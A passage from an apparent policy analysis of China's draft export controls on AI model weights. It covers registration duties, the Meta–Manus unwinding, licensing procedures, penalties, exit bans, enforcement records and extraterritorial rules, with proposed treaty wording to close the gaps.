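These easier routes may not be open to models that the draft would ban from export, such as those trained on core data. MOFCOM excluded hosted access only for *restricted* models, and it offers no automatic licence for prohibited technology. Its answers don't settle whether a foreigner could lawfully use a prohibited model that runs in China.

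### What exporters must register already

The interim registration duty covers new exports of the listed technologies and any that had begun by 16 October 2026 but were not complete. According to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), four situations trigger it:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling intellectual property;
- licensing technology in China for use abroad;
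- a change in the owner or "actual controller" of technology in China to a foreign or other offshore party;
- any other situation that MOFCOM specifies by notice.

The exporter reports who it is, who will receive the technology, the country or region, the intended use and the expected value.

Not every route in the table clearly falls under one of these triggers. Licensing weights to a German customer is clearly covered, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives it as an example. Hosted access from China fits none of the triggers. An open-weight release probably counts as licensing, because the developer gives everyone permission to use the weights. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases and to code shared between companies in the same group.

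Copying a model's weights to the developer's own data centre abroad is harder to classify. The developer sells nothing, licenses nobody and remains in control, so on a literal reading it would not have to register. The same act will need a licence, however, once the draft takes effect. According to Akin, it is unsettled which activities exporters must register.

Announcement 48 does not fully specify which changes of control trigger registration. It does not adopt Chinese company law's definition of an actual controller as a person who can direct a company's conduct in practice. It also does not mention variable interest entities, through which many offshore companies control Chinese businesses by contract instead of by owning shares. The National Law Review concludes that a minority investment would not by itself trigger registration if it changed neither ownership nor control, though special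 rights attached to the shares might.

### The sale and return of Manus

In ChinaTalk's view, the change-of-control trigger "effectively codifies the Manus case", in which Beijing undid the sale of an AI company after the deal had closed.

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human help. Its Chinese developer, Butterfly Effect, moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore after an investment round led by the American firm Benchmark, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026) reports that the company cut its Chinese staff sharply and stopped offering its services in China. Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus. Reuters put the price at about $2 billion.

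MOFCOM responded to Meta's acquisition of Manus on 8 January 2026. Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026) reported that the ministry had reminded companies that they must follow Chinese law when investing abroad. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* added that the ministry would work with other departments to assess the acquisition under the rules on export control, technology export and outbound investment.

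The decision came from a different body under a different law. On 27 April the foreign investment security review office of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to cancel it. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that Meta had already integrated Manus into its business by then. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was mostly a warning, because a finished deal is hard to undo.

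But the parties did undo the sale. By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). Tencent, ZhenFund and Sequoia China, all shareholders before the sale, bought the company back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Manus became independent again on 1 September, with its founders in charge. In October its parent company raised more than $500 million, according to Reuters' *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* (2026).

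The Manus case shows that Beijing can reverse a sale even when the company has moved abroad and the buyer is one of the largest companies in the world. It is much weaker evidence of what counts as an export. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulatory decisions, records the final order as a ruling of the investment review office. Officials never announced whether Manus had exported restricted technology by moving to Singapore or by joining Meta. They could use investment review because there was a sale to cancel, but uploading model weights involves no sale.

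ChinaTalk expects that similar deals would need an export licence, and that moving a company's legal home would no longer take it out of Chinese jurisdiction. The draft may well have that effect, but its text doesn't guarantee it, because the trigger applies to "technology in China" (境内技术). A company that has already moved its staff and code to Singapore could argue that it no longer has any. Officials would have a better case against the move itself, if they learned of it in time. For now, the trigger also leads only to a registration.

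For the transfer clause, the limits of the remedy matter more. Meta returned the shares and disconnected the two companies' systems, but its engineers had worked with the technology for months, and no order can make them forget what they learned. The problem would be worse with model weights, because a buyer could secretly keep a copy.

### Where a transfer commitment would leak

Open-weight release is the largest gap, because an automatic licence cannot impose the clause's ban on passing the weights on. Under the draft, officials would even review a transfer to one recipient more strictly than a release to everyone. They would examine the Hangzhou developer's application to deliver weights to one German hospital, but if it published the same weights for everyone, they would approve the export on filing.

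The transfer clause deliberately does not cover hosted access, but such access makes the clause less effective. A foreign group that wants a model's help finding software flaws can get much of that help through an API, without the weights. Developers can also train a new model on the answers, which raises the distillation problem again.

A developer that hosts its model keeps some control, since it can monitor requests, refuse them and close accounts. Governments can intervene too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restrictions, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Nobody can restrict access in these ways once people have downloaded a model's weights.

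Loose wording leaves some smaller gaps. A developer could call a fairly capable compressed model "lightweight". The exclusion for public technology covers whatever has become public by "other means", according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, so it might cover stolen weights posted on a file-sharing site. And because the Catalogue has no nationality rule, a Chinese company could train a model in an overseas data centre and give the weights to anyone without exporting anything from China. The draft would make such centres easier to build, since computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad are also eligible for automatic licences.

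### The case for leaving open releases free

MOFCOM defends the open-source exemption mainly on development grounds. Its spokesperson described AI as a source of shared prosperity and common security, and linked open technology to building AI capacity in the Global South. The ministry also promised extra help with technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. A university in Nairobi, for example, benefits from downloadable weights because it can adapt the model to local languages and run it on its own machines, and no foreign company can cut off its access.

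A commentary in HK01 supporting the draft argued that it is meant to stop foreigners from taking away whole technology platforms along with their ownership, and that ordinary exchange, academic cooperation and licensing should continue. The controls could also hurt Chinese developers commercially. They rely on openness to win users abroad, and waiting several weeks for an export licence could lose them those users in a market where new models appear every month.

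The simplest argument against controlling public technology, which also lay behind the American rule of January 2025, is that anyone can already get it. This is a good reason not to control weights that are already public, but not a reason to approve a first release automatically, because the developer still has the only copies at that point and refusing approval would keep the weights from becoming public.

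The argument about ownership is sound if the purpose is to keep Chinese technology in Chinese hands, since a developer that publishes its weights still owns them. But a treaty partner would want to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, and ownership makes no difference to that. MOFCOM shares this purpose to some extent, since it warned that non-state actors might obtain the malicious-code technology that the draft would ban.

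So Beijing already accepts that some AI is too dangerous to release. It would disagree with a treaty partner about which AI is that dangerous. For example, a developer that published technology for discovering software vulnerabilities could qualify for automatic approval. But the limits on foreign downloads that MOFCOM discussed with companies in July suggest that officials have at least considered a stricter standard.

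### Wording that would close the leaks

The invented text below would be added to the transfer clause. A "covered model" is one that reaches a listed score on the shared tests proposed for the clause.

> (1) Publishing the weights of a covered model counts as transferring them to every country. No Party shall license publication automatically. (2) For the purposes of this Agreement, theft or unlicensed publication does not make weights public. (3) A compressed or adapted version of a covered model is also covered unless it falls below the listed score on every test. (4) A Party shall also treat it as a transfer when anyone provides the weights to a foreign national in its territory, or when its own nationals or companies abroad provide them to a foreigner. (5) A company that offers foreigners hosted access to a covered model shall verify each customer's identity and close the account of any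 customer who uses the model for a listed harmful purpose.

**Publication.** China already has a rule like paragraph 1. Announcement 62 makes it punishable to disclose controlled rare-earth technology to the public without a licence, unless the technology is already public. It also exempts basic scientific research and whatever an ordinary patent application requires. An AI version would be a heavier burden, because mining companies guard their methods while AI developers compete by publishing theirs. How heavy would depend on the scores. If only a few models a year reached them, most open releases could continue, but the rule would affect the most successful companies.

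The ban on automatic approval has to apply whichever list China uses. In CSET's translation, Article 19 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets MOFCOM allow exports after simple registration in any circumstances it specifies, so moving model weights from the Catalogue to the dual-use list would not be enough to prevent automatic approval.

Paragraph 2 removes any incentive to stage a theft or leak of model weights to get around export controls. However, officials might pursue people for sharing a file that is already available everywhere, which would achieve nothing. They could avoid this by limiting enforcement to whoever leaked the weights and to companies that host copies.

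For small versions of a model, paragraph 3 replaces the undefined word "lightweight" with a test result. Developers often release several versions of a model, and each would need testing. A large company could manage this, but it would be a burden for a small company that adapts somebody else's model.

**Foreign staff and work abroad.** The Export Control Law's nationality rule already covers most of paragraph 4, so China could carry it out by placing the weights on the dual-use list. Using the Catalogue instead would require new wording. Laboratories would have to separate staff by nationality, and forms like those for rare earths would discourage foreign researchers from joining. The draft offers automatic licences for joint projects that use overseas resources, and a treaty would have to withdraw them for covered models, which would hurt joint research. Negotiators might therefore exempt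 foreign employees who work under the developer's security rules and cannot copy the weights.

China can also regulate companies' moves abroad through the State Council's rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026. The rules require investors to comply with both export-control systems. Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains that this requirement covers technology that a company contributes in exchange for shares. The rules also allow a security review of investments in sensitive technology, and officials can order a company to stop an investment or dispose of its shares. If these rules had applied when Manus moved to Singapore, officials could perhaps have reviewed the move before the company had a buyer.

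Paragraph 5, on hosted access, is the hardest to justify in an export-control agreement because hosting a model transfers no technology. Verifying customers' identities would deter some legitimate customers, particularly those who do not want a Chinese company, and possibly Chinese officials, to know who they are. American developers would face the same resistance from customers elsewhere. Resellers could also hide the real users. If negotiators had to choose, they should give up this paragraph before the one on publication, because a developer can withdraw a hosted service as soon as a danger becomes clear.

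## Licensing, inspection and penalties

Once sending a model abroad counts as an export, the developer must apply for a licence, and officials need a way to catch developers that don't. China has a detailed licensing procedure, broad inspection powers and, on paper, heavy fines. But officials designed most of this system for goods that pass through a port, and the best-known cases concern minerals.

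### A dual-use licence step by step

Suppose MOFCOM has put the weights of large models on the dual-use list, and the Hangzhou developer wants to deliver its model to a German hospital. In CSET's translation, the Dual-Use Regulation requires these steps.

1. The developer works out whether the list covers its model. The answer depends on the item's technical performance and not on its customs code, as Han Kun stresses in a review of export control in 2025. A developer that can't tell may ask MOFCOM, whose reply is guidance and not a licence.
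2. The developer sends MOFCOM an application form, proof of identity for its legal representative, main manager and agents, a copy of the contract, and a technical description or test report.
3. It adds an end-user certificate, which states who will use the model and for what. The hospital must also promise not to change the use or pass the weights on without MOFCOM's permission. MOFCOM can ask for a certificate that a German government agency has issued or confirmed.
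4. MOFCOM reviews the application, alone or with other departments, and decides within 45 working days of accepting it.
5. After the export, the developer reports on shipping, arrival, installation and use. It keeps its papers for at least five years.

(Covington's English version of Article 15 of the Export Control Law suggests that only a government agency can issue the certificate. The National People's Congress's Chinese text lets the end user issue it too.)

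A licensing decision can take longer than the 45-day limit, which excludes the time MOFCOM spends on expert opinions, technical identification of the item, and site checks of the exporter or end user. If the export would significantly affect national security, the State Council must approve it, sometimes with the Central Military Commission, and no time limit applies. An application to export one of China's strongest models would probably involve at least one of these delays.

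A site check also reveals less about a model than about a machine. An inspector can see that a machine is still in the factory, but can't tell from the hospital's copy of the weights whether somebody has made another. If an end user won't cooperate with a check, MOFCOM can put it on a watchlist, and its suppliers then lose the easier licences and the 45-day limit. Zhong Lun reports that MOFCOM first used the watchlist in early 2026, against Japanese companies whose end users or end uses MOFCOM couldn't verify.

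Most first-time exporters would get a single-item licence, which allows one export of one item to one end user within a year. A developer that sends its customers a new version every month might need a new licence each time. A general licence lasts up to three years and covers repeated exports to one or more end users. To get one, an exporter needs a working compliance system, a record of past exports and fairly stable customers. An AI company would have no such record when the controls began. Rare-earth exporters were in the same position when MOFCOM put seven rare earths under control in April 2025, and the ministry did not confirm until December that it had approved some general licences, according to Han Kun.

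### A Catalogue licence

The Catalogue procedure is the two-stage one that ByteDance faced in 2020, and it gives provincial officials a larger part.

| | Dual-use licence | Catalogue licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | MOFCOM, alone or with other central departments | Provincial commerce and science departments |
| Before serious negotiations | No approval needed | Letter of intent, decided within 30 working days and valid for three years |
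| Once there is a contract | One review of 45 working days, excluding expert opinions and site checks | A second review of up to 15 working days, on whether the contract is genuine |
| End user's duties | Certificate and a promise not to pass the item on | None in general |
| Remedy after a refusal | Reconsideration only | Reconsideration or court |

The order of the Catalogue's two reviews would make the transfer clause awkward to apply. Officials make the main decision in the first review, before the contract exists, and the second is mostly a check on paperwork. If a licence has to forbid the recipient to pass the weights on, the provincial department would need to write that condition into the letter of intent and then check that the contract includes it.

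Provincial decisions could also differ. Officials in Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, which all have large AI companies, might interpret a phrase like "global leading level" differently, and they have an interest in the success of local companies. Central officials stepped in over TikTok, but a treaty partner would worry more about the applications that never reach central officials. Using the dual-use list would avoid most of this problem, although MOFCOM may also entrust some dual-use work to provincial departments.

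### Refusing a licence under an agreed rule

If China had accepted the transfer clause, MOFCOM would have to refuse some applications that it might prefer to grant. Article 13 of the Export Control Law gives it a ground for doing so, since international obligations and commitments are among the eight factors it weighs. But none of the factors is decisive, so MOFCOM could cite the agreement when refusing one company and then license another because of its good record. To follow an agreed rule, it would have to publish a notice limiting that discretion.

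MOFCOM has issued similar notices before. In Announcement 61 of October 2025, since suspended, it stated that it would in principle refuse licences for rare-earth exports to military users and to anyone on the restricted-party list, according to Han Kun. In January 2026 it banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users and for any other use that would strengthen Japan's military. A notice on model weights could likewise state that MOFCOM will refuse a licence unless the recipient has signed a commitment not to pass the weights on. Under the Catalogue, MOFCOM would have to give the same instruction to every provincial department.

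Under Article 41 of the Export Control Law, a developer refused a licence can seek only administrative reconsideration, a review inside the government. The developer can't sue afterwards, because China's Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing disputes that another statute leaves to officials for a final decision. A company refused a Catalogue licence can choose between reconsideration and a lawsuit under Article 79 of the Foreign Trade Law, in the text Wei gives.

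The finality of Article 41 is mostly an advantage for a treaty partner, because no judge could overturn a refusal that the agreement required. A wrongly granted licence is the bigger risk. Article 41 allows reconsideration only of refusals, so a rival company or a worried scientist in China couldn't use it to object to a licence. The other governments would have to find out about the licence and complain to Beijing.

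### Inspections, customs holds and reports

Inspectors deal with developers that never apply for a licence. Under Article 28 of the Export Control Law, they may enter a company's premises, question its staff, and copy its contracts, accounts and correspondence. They can stop the loading of suspicious items and order a company to bring illegal exports back. With written approval from a senior official, they may also seize items and examine bank accounts.

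These powers would let inspectors read a developer's sales contracts and emails. They probably extend to server logs, although Article 28 doesn't mention computer systems. The power to order items back is of little use for a file that anyone can copy.

Article 38 sets a low fine for obstructing an inspection, RMB 100,000 to 300,000 (about $15,000 to $44,000), though in serious cases officials can also suspend the company's business or revoke its right to export the items concerned. A developer that had sold weights without a licence might find it cheaper to withhold its logs than to let inspectors prove the sale.

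Customs officers also check exports of goods, and the exporter has to show them its licence. If it has none and they have evidence that the goods may be on the dual-use list, they question the exporter and hold the shipment. Under the June 2025 procedure, the exporter had seven working days to submit its documents, according to VATupdate's *China Issues Guidance on Customs Inquiries for Dual-Use Item Exports* (2025). Customs then decided for itself or asked MOFCOM to identify the goods. Akin reports that MOFCOM and the customs administration revised these procedures in October 2026. The hold itself comes from Article 22 of the Dual-Use Regulation, which a revised customs procedure can't change.

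Customs added a rule in June 2026 that would be worth copying for AI. According to Zhong Lun, exporters of goods close to a controlled threshold must now declare on the customs form that the goods are not controlled. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer whose model was close to a threshold would have to declare its size and training computation before sending the weights abroad. Officials could punish a false declaration even if they couldn't prove intent.

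Officials also rely on others to report violations. Article 36 of the Dual-Use Regulation requires agents, carriers, couriers, customs brokers, e-commerce platforms and financial firms to report any suspected violation they discover. A firm that fails to do so risks a fine of up to RMB 100,000, or up to RMB 500,000 in a serious case. The list covers businesses that handle a parcel and its payment, but it doesn't clearly include a website that hosts model weights for free download.

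MOFCOM went further for strategic minerals in Announcement 26 of 2026, in force since 1 July. Anyone can report a violation through the ministry's website or by telephone. People who give their names may receive a reward if the report proves true, and companies that report themselves can expect more lenient treatment. CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control* lists the reportable ways of transferring technology, which are much the same as those in the rare-earth rules of Announcement 62. AI know-how leaves companies in the same ways. MOFCOM could extend the scheme to model weights with another announcement, and a tip from a colleague may be the best evidence that someone has sent a file abroad undetected.

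### What a violation costs

Under Article 34 of the Export Control Law, the fine for exporting without a licence depends on the turnover of the illegal business. If the turnover is RMB 500,000 or more, the fine is five to ten times that amount. If it is less, or there is none, the fine is between RMB 500,000 and RMB 5 million. Officials also confiscate any illegal gains.

Article 73 of the Foreign Trade Law sets the penalties for violating the Catalogue. The fine is one to five times the exporter's illegal gains if those gains are RMB 500,000 or more, and at most RMB 500,000 if they are less. These fines apply only where no other law or regulation sets a penalty. The cap for a violation with little or no gain was RMB 50,000 until the revised law took effect in March 2026.

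| Unlicensed export | Fine under the Export Control Law | Fine under the Foreign Trade Law |
|---|---|---|
| Weights sold for RMB 2 million, all of it gain | RMB 10 to 20 million | RMB 2 to 10 million |
| Weights sold for RMB 2 million, of which RMB 400,000 is gain | RMB 10 to 20 million | Up to RMB 500,000 |
| Weights published free of charge | RMB 500,000 to 5 million | Up to RMB 500,000 |

If the buyer in the first two rows were on the restricted-party list, Article 37 of the Export Control Law would raise the fine to between RMB 20 million and RMB 40 million.

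The free release undermines the transfer clause the most, but its maximum fine is RMB 5 million (about $735,000 at the exchange rate CSET uses), a quarter of the maximum for selling the same material to one customer for RMB 2 million. The money Manus's parent company raised in October would cover the RMB 5 million fine several hundred times over.

Officials can also impose sanctions that don't depend on turnover. Under the Export Control Law they can suspend the company's business in serious cases, refuse to accept its licence applications for five years, and bar the managers responsible from export work for the same period. A criminal conviction bars a manager for life. The Foreign Trade Law allows a similar bar of up to three years. Five years without licences would hurt a developer with foreign customers far more than a fine of RMB 5 million, so these sanctions would have to be the main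 deterrent to free releases.

A better fine would depend on what the model cost to make. If a model cost RMB 300 million to train, a fine of 10% would be RMB 30 million whether the developer sold the weights or gave them away. The legislature would have to amend the Export Control Law to introduce this, because a State Council regulation has to stay within the range of fines that the statute sets.

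The interim duty to register AI exports carries an even weaker penalty. The closest provision seems to be Article 72 of the Foreign Trade Law, which covers companies that fail to register contracts for freely exportable technology. They get a warning, and a fine of up to RMB 50,000 if they still refuse to register. Article 72 may not cover the interim duty, because the technologies concerned are in the process of becoming restricted.

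### Exit bans

Since 15 September 2026, officials have also had explicit power to stop violators from leaving China. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates the rules, State Council Decree 841. Under Article 4, MOFCOM and other departments may bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit on these bans, although it limits bans for immigration offences, and for crimes abroad that endanger national security, to between six months and three years. The department must give the person its reasons in writing unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception that could easily cover an AI case.

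Officials seem to have used exit bans in an AI case before the decree existed. CISTEC notes press reports that officials barred the chief executive of Manus from leaving the country in March 2026, while they were examining the company's sale to Meta. They had not announced any violation.

Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about how far the new power to impose exit bans goes. CISTEC reads it as a clear basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken a particular export rule. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary from Han Kun, argue that a ban requires a violation and that officials can't stop people from leaving just because of their job or employer. The wording supports Song and Guan, but the difference may not matter much, because an older provision already lets State Council departments stop anyone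 from leaving if their departure may endanger national security or interests.

An exit ban could deter a free release of model weights better than a fine. An engineer who posts weights online earns nothing that officials could confiscate, but may well want to attend conferences or work abroad. Song and Guan advise companies to check, before their AI researchers travel, what the researchers know and whether cloud storage, remote access, conversations or portable devices could pass on controlled technology. In *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), CMS expects Chinese companies to become more cautious about technology deals, and the deals to take longer as a result.

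The exit ban has a gap as a way of enforcing an agreement, because it applies only if the violation threatens *China's* industrial or technological security. Officials could probably argue that releasing a leading Chinese model meets this test. That would be harder if the model had no great commercial value and was dangerous mainly to people in other countries, for instance because it could attack foreign power grids.

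### The enforcement record

Chinese enforcement is growing quickly from a low base. Han Kun searched a legal database for published penalty decisions that mention dual-use items and found 14 for 2020, 18 for 2021, 75 for 2022, 115 for 2023, 99 for 2024 and 238 for 2025. Some of the growth may come from officials publishing more decisions or from longer control lists. But the 2025 increase is too large to come only from more publication, and it coincided with a national campaign.

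On 9 May 2025, the office that coordinates export control began a campaign with MOFCOM, the police, customs and other agencies to stop the smuggling of strategic minerals such as rare earths, tungsten, antimony and indium. They looked for false declarations, hidden cargo and shipments through third countries. Han Kun reports that MOFCOM, the police and customs now share data, so an odd entry in one agency's records can start a joint investigation. If the police treat a case as smuggling, the company faces criminal charges and not just a fine.

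The fines in ordinary cases are far below the range in Article 34. Han Kun describes two from 2025:

- A company tried to export 20,440 kilograms of bismuth, worth RMB 1.6 million, without a licence. Customs in Tianjin fined it RMB 500,000, or 31% of the value.
- A company declared 6,613 kilograms of magnets, worth about RMB 1.42 million, as ordinary goods. They contained samarium, a rare earth under control. Customs in Shanghai fined it RMB 425,000, or 30%.

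If the value of the goods counts as turnover, Article 34 would have required fines of at least RMB 8 million in the first case and RMB 7 million in the second. The actual fines were probably lower partly because the bismuth company cooperated and withdrew its shipment, and the magnet company later obtained a licence for similar goods. Still, at 30% of value, the fine for selling model weights for RMB 2 million would be RMB 600,000, rather than the RMB 10 to 20 million under Article 34. A treaty partner that read only the statute would greatly overestimate the deterrent.

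Officials have taken tougher action against individuals in more serious cases. Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026) reports that officials detained two Japanese employees of a large Japanese company in Dalian in May 2026, on suspicion of smuggling items reportedly involving rare earths. In June, a Chinese optics company disclosed that the customs anti-smuggling bureau in Shanghai had taken compulsory measures against its chairman. The company had allegedly declared lenses containing germanium as ordinary glass, and customs reportedly reviewed about three years of its export records.

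None of these cases involves software or an AI model. The closest is Manus, where officials announced no penalty for an illegal export. The lack of such cases doesn't show that Chinese companies have obeyed the Catalogue's AI entries since 2020. Most exporters of recommendation algorithms have attracted much less attention than ByteDance, and an unlicensed transfer leaves nothing for customs to find. Officials may also have handled some cases with unpublished warnings.

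### Files that never pass through customs

The mineral cases depended on physical evidence and customs declarations. Officers could test a lens for germanium and compare the result with three years of forms. Exporting a model leaves no comparable evidence. If the Hangzhou developer's 2.4 trillion parameters take up one byte each, the file is 2.4 terabytes, which a commercial connection of 10 gigabits a second can send abroad in 32 minutes. The file also fits on a portable drive. Neither route triggers the customs procedure that gives an exporter seven working days to answer questions.

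Officials' chances of catching a violation depend on the kind of transfer. A public release is easy to notice, because the developer wants people to find it, but by then it is too late to stop the copying. A sale leaves a contract, a payment record and usually some correspondence, all of which inspectors can demand. A private transfer without payment, such as a copy sent to a foreign partner or to the developer's own subsidiary abroad, is harder to detect. Officials would probably learn of it only from an employee or another government, as they did in some of the fentanyl cases.

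MOFCOM could make private transfers harder to hide by requiring developers to log every copy of a covered model's weights and everyone with access to them. The Dual-Use Regulation already lets MOFCOM attach conditions to licences and publish compliance guidelines. But licence conditions bind only companies that apply, and guidelines are only advice, so requiring all developers of covered models to keep these logs would need a new rule. The shared testing proposed for the transfer clause would help by giving officials a list of models to watch before anyone tried to export them.

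Logs would work best against violations by companies, which have to keep many employees quiet. They would be less effective against a single engineer with permission to handle the weights, who could copy them for an apparently legitimate reason and carry them out of the building. A developer can reduce that risk by storing the weights so that no one person can copy them all, but Chinese export law doesn't require this. An agreement that relied on export licences would also need security rules for developers.

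## Controls on transfers between foreign countries

An export licence controls only the first transfer of a model or chip. Suppose MOFCOM lets the Hangzhou developer deliver its weights to a German hospital. The hospital's software supplier could keep a copy and sell it to a third-country company that MOFCOM would have refused. Nothing leaves China in that sale, and no Chinese company is involved. Similarly, a dealer in Malaysia can legally import Chinese accelerators and then resell them in another country.

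The transfer clause is meant to prevent this by requiring each licence to forbid the recipient from passing on the weights. The Dual-Use Regulation already requires end users to make a similar promise. But the promise binds only the hospital that made it. To reach the supplier, which made no promise, China has to claim authority over foreigners who deal with each other abroad.

### Liability without a list of duties

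Article 44 of the Export Control Law extends liability, in general terms, to people and organisations outside China. In the National People's Congress's English text, they are liable if they break the law's export-control rules and thereby endanger China's national security and interests or obstruct "the fulfillment of nonproliferation and other international obligations". The second ground would be valuable for a binding AI treaty, because officials could act against a supplier for obstructing the treaty without having to argue that a sale between two foreign companies harmed China.

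But the law doesn't spell out what foreigners have to do. Article 45 extends it to "re-export" without defining the word. In their commentary *CHINA: An Introduction to International Trade*, Yang and Tong, lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office, attribute the missing definition to caution. They point out that the European Union, unlike the United States, sees too little basis in international law for this kind of jurisdiction over re-exports.

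### The three rules in Article 49

The State Council went further in 2024. Article 49 of its Dual-Use Regulation allows MOFCOM to require people outside China to follow the regulation when they transfer certain items to specific countries, regions, organisations or individuals. The names in the left-hand column of the table below are informal.

| Rule | What it covers, in CSET's translation | AI example |
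|---|---|---|
| Content rule | Foreign-made dual-use items that contain specific Chinese dual-use items | A server built in Malaysia around Chinese accelerators |
| Technology rule | Foreign-made dual-use items produced with specific Chinese technologies or other Chinese dual-use items | A chip made in Malaysia to a controlled Chinese design |
| Origin rule | Specific Chinese dual-use items themselves | The hospital's copy of the weights, resold unchanged |

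None of these rules applies automatically. According to Yang and Tong, MOFCOM has to issue an announcement that explicitly extends a control to transfers abroad.

MOFCOM first controlled transfers between foreign countries in Announcement 46 of December 2024, a day after the United States put 136 Chinese entities on its restricted list. The ministry stopped licensing exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and made anyone in any country liable for passing these goods from China to American buyers. The announcement applied only the origin rule, and only to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that Beijing has suspended the ban on these minerals until 27 January 2027 but still forbids exports to US military users.

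### Announcement 61 on rare earths

MOFCOM went much further on 9 October 2025, when it used all three rules at once in Announcement 61 (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, 2025). Foreign companies would need a MOFCOM licence to ship certain rare-earth magnets, and sputtering targets (materials used to deposit thin films on chips), from one foreign country to another.

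- Under the content rule, a foreign-made product needed a licence if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of its value.
- Under the technology rule, it needed one if its maker had used Chinese technology for mining, smelting, magnet-making or recycling.
- Under the origin rule, the listed Chinese materials and products needed a licence wherever they were.

MOFCOM's policy was to refuse licences to companies on its restricted-party list or watchlist, and to any subsidiary in which such a company held at least 50% of the shares. Research on AI with potential military uses would get case-by-case review.

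These controls largely follow an American design. US regulators have long applied a minimum-content rule, which gives them control over a foreign product if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value. They also apply a foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain American technology even if they contain no American parts. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) matches the first two Chinese rules to these. The firm also sees the 50% rule as a direct response to a similar American rule issued ten days earlier. MOFCOM's own stated reason was that foreigners had been passing Chinese rare earths on for military use.

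Article 49 refers to transfers to *specific* countries or recipients, but MOFCOM applied Announcement 61 to every destination outside China. A foreign company might object that this exceeds the article. If MOFCOM's reading stands, the ministry could carry out an AI agreement's transfer clause that covers all recipients without first naming them.

The content and technology rules were due to start on 1 December 2025, but Beijing paused its October controls before then, so MOFCOM has never had to administer either rule.

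### How the 0.1% test works

Suppose a factory in Vietnam makes a small magnet module with Chinese dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets withstand heat. The factory sells the module to a buyer in Germany for $200, and the dysprosium in it is worth 30 cents. The value of neodymium, the main rare earth in such magnets, does not count.

| Product shipped from Vietnam | Price | Chinese dysprosium | Share of value | MOFCOM licence |
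|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module | $200 | $0.30 | 0.15% | Needed |
| A motor with one module | $500 | $0.30 | 0.06% | Not needed |
| A motor with four modules | $500 | $1.20 | 0.24% | Needed |

The result depends on the price as well as the contents. If the factory charged $320 for the module, the share would fall to 0.09% and the sale would need no licence.

A buyer can't tell by looking at a motor whether it contains controlled Chinese content, so MOFCOM designed a system of declarations. Each seller tells the next recipient in writing what share of the item is controlled Chinese content and that exporting it again requires a licence. The duty to get a licence therefore passes to each company that receives the goods, which would not happen if only the first buyer made an end-user promise.

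### A Chinese model fine-tuned or distilled abroad

Suppose MOFCOM has put the weights of powerful models on the dual-use list and issued an AI version of Announcement 61. A German software company buys a licensed copy of the Hangzhou developer's weights for RMB 2 million and wants to supply a customer in Brazil.

If a foreign recipient of a Chinese model sends the weights unchanged to another foreign country, the origin rule applies. If it fine-tunes the model first, the content rule fits best, because the new model still consists largely of the Chinese one. MOFCOM could also argue that the fine-tuned weights are still the same Chinese item, so the origin rule still applies.

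If the German company instead distils the model into a new one, the product contains none of the Chinese weights, so only the technology rule could apply. That rule seems to cover the new model, since it applies to products made with "other dual-use items" from China, and the licensed weights would be such an item. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if the company had never held the weights and had collected the original model's answers through an API. MOFCOM could bring the distilled model within the rule by listing access to the original as a controlled service, but it would have to depart from its position in October, when it placed hosted access outside the Catalogue's controls.

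A value threshold would work badly for models because the Chinese share depends on whether the original model is valued by its licence price or its training cost. If the German company pays RMB 2 million for the licence and spends RMB 18 million on fine-tuning, the Chinese share is 10% by price. If the original model cost RMB 300 million to train, the share is 94% by cost. A model that the developer donated would have a share of zero by price. With a 0.1% threshold, the choice between price and cost would seldom matter for a paid licence. At a licence price of RMB 2 million, the finished model would have to be worth more than RMB 2 billion for the Chinese share to fall below the threshold.

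The shared tests proposed for the transfer clause would work better than any percentage threshold. The content and technology rules cover a foreign-made product only if it is itself a controlled item. MOFCOM could define the controlled item as any model that reaches a listed score on those tests. The German company would then need a licence to pass on a distilled model that kept the dangerous ability, but not one that had lost it.

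**Proof of origin.** MOFCOM's rare-earth declaration could serve as a template. An AI version would need to list the model whose weights the company started from, any models whose outputs it trained on, the Chinese licence and its conditions, and the new model's test scores. Officials could check the starting model by comparing the two sets of weights, because a lightly fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent. Distillation leaves no such match, so officials would need the German company's training data and its records of how it used the Chinese model, and they can't inspect an office in Munich without German help. The five-year duty to keep records falls on exporters, so MOFCOM would have to write it into the recipient's promise as well.

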